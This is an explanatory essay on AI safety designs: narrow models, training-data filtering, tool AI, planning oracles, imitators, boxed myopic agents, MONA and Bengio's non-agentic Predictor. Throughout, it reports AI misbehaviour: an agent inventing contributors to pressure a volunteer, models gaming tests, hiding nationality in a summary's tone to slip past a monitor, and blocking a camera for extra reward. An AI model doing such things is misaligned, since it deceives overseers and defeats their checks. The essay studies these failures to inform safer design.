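They also disagreed about what counted as useful work. Ngo expected early systems to create wealth, make scientific advances and help with alignment research. Yudkowsky expected that three months to two years after the first general AI, too many groups would be able to build one that could destroy the world. He counted only work that would prevent this, and he knew of no way to do it with theorems alone. If a rock could save the world, he remarked, "I can build you a very safe rock". By this standard, a narrow AI could cure several diseases and still fall short. But the standard depends on his forecast, and people who don't share it have much more use for a safe AI confined to a field like chemistry.

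### Evolution as a precedent

Humans are the only species that does advanced science, and they are also good at gaining power. Ngo doubted that this tells us much about machines. A genome can pass on very little knowledge, so every human has to learn about the world from the beginning, which favoured a general ability to learn. Our ancestors also spent their days surviving rather than solving mathematical problems. Developers can give a neural network enormous amounts of knowledge directly and choose the tasks it trains on. Yudkowsky accepted both differences. Ngo added that humans want power mainly because they evolved to compete for it within their tribes, but Yudkowsky did not think this was the only reason.

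The evidence from humans is also subject to a selection effect. Evolution never rewarded proving theorems, so any species that proves them must be using abilities that evolved for other purposes. We would see this reuse in humans whether or not mathematics requires it. So the fact that humans do science with general-purpose reasoning doesn't show that a mind trained for science from the start would have to.

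Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was a poor guide as well. He saw it as a huge store of shallow patterns, and suspected that bigger versions of it would not be enough to produce truly general AI. He expected that future systems able to do most profitable tasks at a sufficiently superhuman level would also be liable to generalise to taking over.

### Specialised models against general ones

If science relies on general reasoning, general models should be good at it, and models trained only for science should do worse. Researchers have since compared the two many times, though none of them did so to settle this debate.

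The most striking result comes from chemistry. Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*, gave models 60 molecules with known properties and asked them to predict the same property for 40 others. They compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with models that other researchers had trained on large collections of molecular structures. For the first five properties below, the score is

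$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value for a molecule, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The last property is a yes-or-no question, which Ostarkov and colleagues scored on a similar scale.

| Property | GPT-6 Astra | Best chemical model |
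|---|---|---|
| Internal energy | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Energy of the lowest empty electron orbital | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Energy released or absorbed on dissolving in water | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Solubility in water | 0.92 | −4.66 |
| Preference for fat over water | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Blocking the enzyme BACE1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The specialised models caught up when they had more data. On the orbital energies, the best of them scored 0.91 with 1,000 examples and 0.97 with 10,000. Astra scored 0.93 with 1,000. Ostarkov and colleagues conclude that knowing which molecules exist is no substitute for knowing their properties and the laws that govern them. They compare training on structures alone to teaching a language model a list of words without sentences.

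The comparison slightly overstates Astra's advantage over narrow models. The test molecules come from well-known public datasets, so a general model's training data may have included some of the answers. To check, the researchers shuffled the labels on the examples, and the general models still did unexpectedly well. They may have memorized answers, or disregarded the nonsensical examples and relied on chemistry learned in training. The chemical models were also weaker than another narrow method. A standard set of hand-made molecular descriptors, combined with a model trained on tables of data, scored 0.86 on the energy of dissolving, much closer to Astra's 0.97.

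Other tests give mostly similar results. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests reasoning from images of experimental evidence. Four science-specialised models averaged 25.0% on it, and 24 general ones averaged 37.3%. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) also found general commercial models ahead in most cases, by a wider margin in logical reasoning than in scientific knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect if there were a common core. But the general models may be larger and better trained, and *Science Edge Evaluation* cautions that its comparison can't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of such differences.

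*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a large model trained on many sciences with a smaller biology-only model, and controls for the biological data. Both models were trained on the same data, though the text was rewritten to be more fluent for the larger one. The larger model scored 78.14 against 2.57 on a task about fluorescent proteins, and 72.70 against 19.79 on classifying what enzymes do. Because it was both bigger and trained on more fields, the comparison doesn't show how much the breadth contributed.

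Specialised models still outperform general ones in some areas. *Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery* (2026) finds that GPT-4 and OpenAI's o-series consistently do worse than specialised models at predicting how molecules act on living things. These are older general models, but Astra's defeat on BACE1 fits the same pattern. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025), reports that models fine-tuned for a field usually beat general models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, but warns that studies are difficult to compare directly because their tasks and measures differ so much.

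In mathematics, specialised systems write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *LAMP* (2026) recounts that AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad this way. By the time *Goedel-Architect* (2026) appeared, Numina-Lean-Agent had solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard undergraduate exam. This fits Yudkowsky's view that theorem-proving is the easiest field to separate from the others. But developers made several leading provers by fine-tuning large language models, which had already learned a great deal besides mathematics.

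On balance, breadth helps with science, especially where data is scarce, so a developer who gives it up will often get worse performance. This supports only half of Yudkowsky's claim, because he also held that training an AI for science gives it the ability to take over, and none of these tests measures that. AlphaFold is a clear case of an AI that gained scientific skill without gaining that ability.

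### Turning down a general learner

Yudkowsky also considered how to restrict a general learner, in case the useful work needs one. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. For example, it would paint one car pink and then stop. It could ask its users questions before and during the work. Its designers would have to specify only what counts as doing the task safely, not everything that people value. Specifying how to cure cancer without killing patients is still hard, but it is easier than specifying all of ethics. Yudkowsky thought this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One disadvantage is that such an AI would continually tempt the people who give it orders.

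This design limits the AI's goal but leaves its knowledge broad. Christiano objected in the comments that it needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision, which would quickly become impractical. He preferred an AI that predicts what instruction a human would give and follows it. He thought its mistakes would mostly be harmless, because even a poor predictor of people would predict that they won't ask it to kill them. Yudkowsky replied that getting a cautious AI to make a burrito with few side effects is much easier than getting it to predict correctly everything that people would think about burrito-making. They didn't resolve this disagreement, which affects how much work a task-limited AI could do in a day.

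An AI with limited tasks also needs only limited abilities. Arbital's *Limited AGI* sums up the approach as "don't run the search". Designers would build an AI that never searches through dangerous plans, rather than try to make sure that such a search returns a safe one. This is difficult because a general learner uses the same machinery to learn about cars and planes, so designers can't set its abilities in the two areas at different levels. The AI may also have an instrumental reason to increase its own abilities in many situations, and designers would need to remove that reason in all of them.

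Yudkowsky's most specific restriction is on modelling minds. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that understands materials and technology extremely well but isn't allowed to model minds in any detail, except in a few approved ways. Such an AI couldn't work out how to manipulate its programmers and would have more trouble improving itself, but it might still invent nanotechnology. The agent in AISI's tests that created fake contributors to pressure a volunteer needed some model of how the volunteer would react.

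The restriction would be hard to maintain. The AI would have to notice whenever it was modelling people, even indirectly through something they partly affect, such as traffic or a market. If the AI proposed a new topic involving people every second and human monitors had to approve each one, the monitors would face 86,400 decisions a day. The AI would also be unable to help with problems that involve human psychology, including much of the research on what people value. One commenter found it shocking to imagine developers accepting such a loss of ability. The same commenter argued that if an AI is safe only until it starts to think about people, something is so deeply wrong with it that it will probably cause trouble in another way. That seems a good reason not to rely on the restriction alone, though it could still have some value as one barrier among several.

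### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Developers can control what a model reads, even though there is no module they can turn down. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models that know little about biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the harmless ones. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the unfiltered text.

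The filtered models scored at about chance when they judged answers to test questions one at a time, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. A few hundred steps of further training can usually undo safeguards that developers add after the original training, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Those tokens amount to only about 0.05% of the text used in the original training, so a determined attacker could do more, although O'Brien and colleagues expect that good material would be expensive to collect.

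This is real progress on confining knowledge, but the conditions were favourable. The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and the harmless questions only stood in for dangerous knowledge. The models also did well on questions about the missing knowledge when given a passage that contained the answer. An added safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of the topic helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

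An agent with a search engine may therefore be able to fill the gap in its knowledge by looking something up. O'Brien and colleagues think this could benefit companies that keep control of their models, because they could give trusted users access to a database on the subject and withhold it from everyone else. A company could then adjust what a model can draw on for each user without needing separate modules inside the model.

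O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. Virology falls in the first group. Persuasion, the wish to finish a task, and the fact that computers have off-switches appear throughout human writing, so a developer could not get rid of them by removing any 8% of documents.

### Keeping the dangerous combination apart

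Aguirre proposes that nobody should build systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, at least until people know how to do so safely. Systems that lack at least one of these properties, such as AlphaFold, would be allowed. He describes the scope of narrow AI as predictable, even though its results are not.

He wants governments to enforce this by setting hard limits on the computation that companies use to train and run AI. He considers this practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless, while developers of more limited systems would have some protection. The systems closest to the dangerous combination would need the strongest safety guarantees before anyone could build or release them.

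Of the two main measures, a limit on computation is relatively easy to check, but it measures a system's size rather than its breadth. It could therefore cover a very large protein model and not an efficient general agent. Liability fits the three properties better, but it requires a court or regulator to decide how general and autonomous a system is, and it mostly takes effect after the harm. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Aguirre conceded that some narrow abilities may be hard to get without building a general system. He doubted, for example, that anyone could make a system that wrote good poetry but couldn't write essays.

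For this reason he doesn't insist that every system be narrow. The "Tool AI" he recommends may include general models of about human ability, combined with narrow systems and kept under reliable human control. Most of the safety then has to come from limiting autonomy, which is also the easiest of the three properties for someone else to add. A user can add much of the missing autonomy by connecting a permitted general model to the internet and having a simple program feed its answers back to it as new instructions. The rules would therefore have to cover how people assemble and run these systems as well as how companies train them.

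## Could an AI that only answers, predicts or imitates do it safely?

Instead of narrowing what an AI knows, designers could take away part of what makes it an agent. Such a system might understand markets, software and people as well as any planner does, yet lack the step that turns this understanding into harmful action. Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* divides what an agent does into a loop of five steps:

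1. It observes the world.
2. It uses its observations to build a model.
3. It uses the model to forecast the effects of possible actions.
4. It chooses the action whose forecast consequences it values most.
5. It carries out that action, then observes the result and starts again.

The main proposals change the loop in different places:

| Design | What changes |
|---|---|
| Agent with a text-only channel | Nothing inside the system, but people stand between its words and other actions |
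| Tool AI | Step 5: it displays the best option and leaves the action to people |
| Planning oracle | Step 4: it ranks plans as if people were certain to follow them |
| Imitator | Steps 3 and 4: it does what a particular person would do |
| Boxed, short-sighted agent | Step 4: it counts only the rewards it gets before anything can leave a sealed room |
| Agent trained on approval | Step 4, through training: each action earns credit only for itself, not for what follows |
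| Pure predictor | Steps 4 and 5: it makes forecasts and stops there |

### Showing the route instead of driving it

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for removing the last step. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents.

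Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into taking it. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while the agent performs the action. If programmers can separate the two stages, as they can in most software, they can leave out the second. He thought general AI could work this way too, and that people could use it to test a proposed goal before giving that goal to an agent.

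Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that summarizing an AI's reasoning is harder than it sounds. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and someone asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A program might also recommend a DNA sequence because the resulting protein cures cancer. Biologists could now check the protein's shape with AlphaFold, but they would still have to trust the program's claim that it cures cancer.

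Designers might therefore tell the program to choose explanations that people understand. The program would then select its output by the predicted effect on the user's mind, which is step 4 again. If it aims to make the user happy, it may recommend drugs, as in the heroin story. One reader imagined a patient asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells the patient that death is certain and close, because it predicts that the patient will then take their own life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

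This is a good objection to a program that optimises its explanations, but not to one that displays its results in a fixed format, as a map does. Drivers can judge a route because they know what roads are. The tool design is less reassuring when plans are harder for users to judge, which is also when people most need a superhuman planner.

### Words are actions too

Restricting an agent to text is a weaker safeguard than it looks. According to Arbital, if nothing else about the design changes, the agent acts by writing, and its readers are part of the environment it tries to influence. It still picks whatever output it expects to have the best consequences. The agent in AISI's tests that invented contributors to pressure a volunteer acted mostly through text.

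A planning oracle changes the choice itself. Suppose plan P is worth 10 if people carry it out, but there is only a 0.3 chance that they will. Plan Q is worth 6, with a 0.9 chance. A plan that nobody carries out is worth nothing. An agent that counts its influence on people calculates

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{propose } P] = 0.3 \times 10 = 3, \qquad \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{propose } Q] = 0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$$

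and proposes Q. The oracle assumes that people will obey, so it compares 10 with 6 and proposes P.

This removes the incentive to manipulate the people who decide. Suppose misleading wording would raise the chance that they carry out P to 0.7. P would then be worth 7 to the agent, more than Q, so the agent would have a reason to mislead them. The oracle rates P at 10 however it words the proposal.

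The plan may still be dangerous. The oracle searches for plans as widely as an agent would, and if its measure of value ignores poisoned rivers, it will propose a plan that poisons one. A plan might also include deceiving other people or giving a machine control of something important. If people are unlikely to accept P, they may have a good reason, which the oracle disregards. This design leaves people as the only safeguard against bad plans, though it gives the oracle no reason to weaken that safeguard.

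"Assuming that people obey" is also ambiguous. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* asked whether the program should treat people's obedience as evidence about the world. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and a business plan is worth 10 in a boom and 0 in a slump, but people would follow it only in a boom. Following the plan regardless is worth 5 on average. A program that treats obedience as evidence of a boom will rate it at 10, and will tend to overrate every plan that people follow only when things are going well.

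### Copying a person

An imitator does what it predicts a certain person would do, rather than choosing the action that would work best. Imitation is appealing because it copies the person's scruples as well as their methods. In the earlier test example, an imitator of an honest programmer would not tamper with the grader.

Arbital objects that an AI imitating someone who plans must represent planning somewhere inside itself, so the dangers of planning may return. It is hard to see how the AI could avoid this, since predicting a chess master's next move takes much of the same analysis that the master does. But in a faithful copy, the planning serves the person's goals and stops where the person would stop, so the copy should be about as dangerous as that person would be with the same speed and access.

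Even a faithful copy of a person could be a problem at scale. Suppose someone makes 20 decisions a day, and one in 10,000 is reckless. That person would make one reckless decision every 500 days on average, but a thousand copies would make two a day. A faithful copy also can't find a cure that the person couldn't have found with more time, so the design gives up much of what people hope to get from superhuman AI.

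Language models are the existing systems closest to imitators, but they learn from vast numbers of writers rather than one carefully chosen person, and they may pick up the power-seeking personas that worry Amodei. The objection about planning is therefore more serious for them, because nobody has chosen whose goals the imitated planning will serve.

### An agent with no use for the outside world

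Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, kept the full loop of action, observation and reward but tried to make power useless to the agent. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1.

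The agent works in episodes and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps. By the time its actions can affect the outside world, it has already received every reward it is trying to get. It therefore has no reason to seek power there, even if it knows how.

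Cohen and colleagues proved that such an agent would eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor. The mentor takes over for a whole episode when the agent expects to learn a lot from watching, and the share of episodes where this happens shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that from the start, the agent considers the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting as possibilities. To guarantee this, the agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternative worlds, so nobody could run it. Cohen and colleagues hope that practical systems could borrow the agent's design.

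The sealed room doesn't ensure safety if the agent has false beliefs. If it wrongly thought that outside events affected its rewards during the episode, it would have a reason to influence them. Cohen and colleagues therefore specify which models of the world the agent may consider and make a further assumption about them. They conclude that the agent is *probably* unambitious *in the limit*, which doesn't rule out ambitious behavior while it is still learning.

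The agent may still be quite ambitious inside the room. An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 for each of 40 remaining steps would lose a total reward of 32 if the operator left, so it has a reason to keep them there. A time limit on each episode caps how much it can gain this way. The operator also has to award the reward before anyone can try out the agent's advice. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the agent could propose groundbreaking cancer research, but it would be rewarded for research that looks promising to the operator, whether or not it works.

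### Approval for each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a practical training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and the rewards that follow, so an agent can learn to set up a trick now that pays off later. MONA credits each action only with

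$$r^{I} + r^{A}$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose individual steps make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues note that Christiano's approval-directed agents had a similar aim.

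One experiment with MONA closely resembles the software-test example. A language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the code that follows earns 0.95 on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the first step with the sum of both rewards, which is 1.85 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA credits the first step with 0.9 in either case, so the agent gains nothing by making the tests easy. In the experiment, the model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

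In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's finances with suspicion, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

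The third experiment was a simple grid world in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. Each block added 1 to the agent's reward and each move subtracted 0.01, so the agent could get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in a second block, as long as this took fewer than 100 extra moves. An agent with a long planning horizon did this, but the MONA agent didn't.

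The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, and the model being trained soon learned to pass nationality to the copy. The overseer therefore has to judge plans by whether they seem good in advance, even though some brilliant plans won't. AlphaGo's baffling move against Lee Sedol, for example, would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way.

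MONA also can't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as the earlier loophole of writing code that recognises the tests. Nor does it stop a model from pursuing harmful plans for reasons that didn't come from this training. Farquhar and colleagues recommend it for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate, not for current ones, where they think better monitoring is enough. The experiments give some evidence that the mechanism works, but the two with language models had only two steps each, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for days.

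### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build AI that makes forecasts without choosing actions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. It would help researchers and act as a guardrail that can block an AI agent's dangerous actions. LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). It aims for high intelligence while limiting the other two.

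Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give the fullest account so far in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They suspect that models trained to imitate people pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding models for answers people like makes this worse. Their Predictor would estimate only how likely statements are to be true. Its training data would record most text as "someone claimed X", so that the Predictor learns to explain claims instead of repeating them. Training would also never reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers, a property they call consequence invariance.

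A system that only predicts can still affect the world. If a trusted Predictor announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it announces that the bank is safe, the bank may survive. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which to give. Bengio and colleagues would leave such choices to separate code whose criteria people can inspect.

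That code would also withhold any answer that raises the odds of a specified harm too much, compared with giving no answer. The increase is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

where $p_1$ is the predicted probability of harm if the system releases the answer and $p_0$ the probability if it doesn't. An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2% has a Δ of about 0.70. One that raises it from 0.1% to 0.12% has a Δ of about 0.18. With a limit of 0.5, the system would release only the second answer.

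The guardrail depends on an honest Predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous one would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training is very unlikely to produce this by accident. Their theorem is

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \leq C \times R$$

Before training begins, some share of the Predictors at each level of training error is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the most that training can multiply it. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

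Nobody has measured C or R. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once one accepts that C is bounded, so the argument is about whether C and R are small. The case for a small C is that training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. This is sensible, but a Predictor could still learn to plan because planning helps it predict, as the earlier discussion of trained planners suggests. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner would still need a rare pattern of coordinated errors to do harm. They admit that they haven't fully solved the problem of beliefs that the system holds but can't put into words.

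The LawZero team has specified what its method for labelling claims must achieve but hasn't yet supplied an algorithm. Its argument also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) reports that the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions and is now researching agentic extensions. One critic, in *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, expects that even a successful version would have the same kind of alignment failures as agents. The extensions make this worry more pressing because they would restore the steps the original design removed.

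A pure predictor might instead be useless, if Arbital is right that a capable AI has to choose which thoughts to pursue. Bengio and colleagues address this by adding a component that proposes explanations for the Predictor to evaluate. This component searches for good explanations, not for ways to change the world. It is an open question whether this would be powerful enough to compete with ordinary AI systems.

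### Why tools turn into agents

Even if one of these designs works, people may prefer an agent. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more useful than tools and better at learning.

On usefulness, he argues that people want results rather than advice. Like Aguirre, he points out that human approval slows everything down. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, even infinitely fast AI can make it at most 1/h times faster. If human checks take half the time, for example, the process can become at most twice as fast. People can also reduce quality. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, humans at first chose most of the moves, and later picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

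Gwern argues that a system learns faster if it can choose what to examine. Suppose it has to find the lowest effective dose among 1,000 candidates. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it can halve the range every time and finish in 10 tests. If it can't choose the tests, it may need hundreds. He adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

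The last point is true of the best possible agent, but not necessarily of the one a company manages to train. Many of Gwern's examples also concern choices inside the computer, such as which part of an input to process more closely. A system can make these choices without being able to send an email or spend money. Karnofsky suggested that a tool could get outside data by recommending experiments to people, or by using a short list of safe ways to collect it itself. That would be slower but would keep much of the benefit.

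The history of chat models supports the argument about usefulness. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes how language models progressed from answering questions to serving as assistants, and then to working as general-purpose agents that use tools. Developers turned question-answering systems into agents even though those systems were already useful, much as Gwern would have predicted.

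The evidence on whether an AI needs to act in order to learn is more mixed. Language models such as GPT-3 gained broad knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing the text or taking any actions. To that extent, Karnofsky was right that general AI could start out as a tool. But developers have since used reinforcement learning to make models better at long tasks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had trained with tools. So agency seems to have mattered more for learning to use knowledge than for acquiring it.

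### Could law or coordination change the incentive?

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. A safe tool also doesn't by itself stop someone else from building a dangerous agent. Karnofsky answered that this problem calls for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

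Law can change what is profitable. Suppose a company would earn 100 from an agent and 60 from a tool, and the agent has a 1% chance of causing 6,000 of harm to other people. The expected harm is 60. If the company doesn't have to pay for it, the agent is more profitable. If it does, the agent is worth only 40, and the company chooses the tool. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying 2,000, its expected cost is only 20, and the agent is again more profitable, at 80. Liability therefore has to be combined with insurance or another way to ensure that companies can pay.

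Coordination matters when a company would accept a slower product but fears losing customers to a competitor. In the discussion of Karnofsky's objection, one commenter was certain that somebody would build agents however safe the alternatives were. Another pointed out that nobody seems to have built cobalt bombs, but conceded that such weapons need huge infrastructure, while an agent would need only information once computers were powerful enough. That is not yet true of the most capable systems, which need large numbers of specialised chips for training. Coordination is harder between military rivals because no court has authority over all of them. Gwern describes the Pentagon as sliding towards autonomous drones despite its promises to keep a human in the loop.

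A rule can preserve some of the safety of tools without banning agents. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps that each take an agent one second, and a person needs a minute to approve a step. If every step needs approval, the task takes 61 times as long. If only the 10 most consequential steps do, it takes 1.6 times as long, which many companies could probably accept. Such a rule requires a reliable way to identify those 10 steps. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a role for Bengio's Predictor in assessing an agent's proposed actions. If an agent proposes to deploy a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before the patch goes live, with independent checks as backup.
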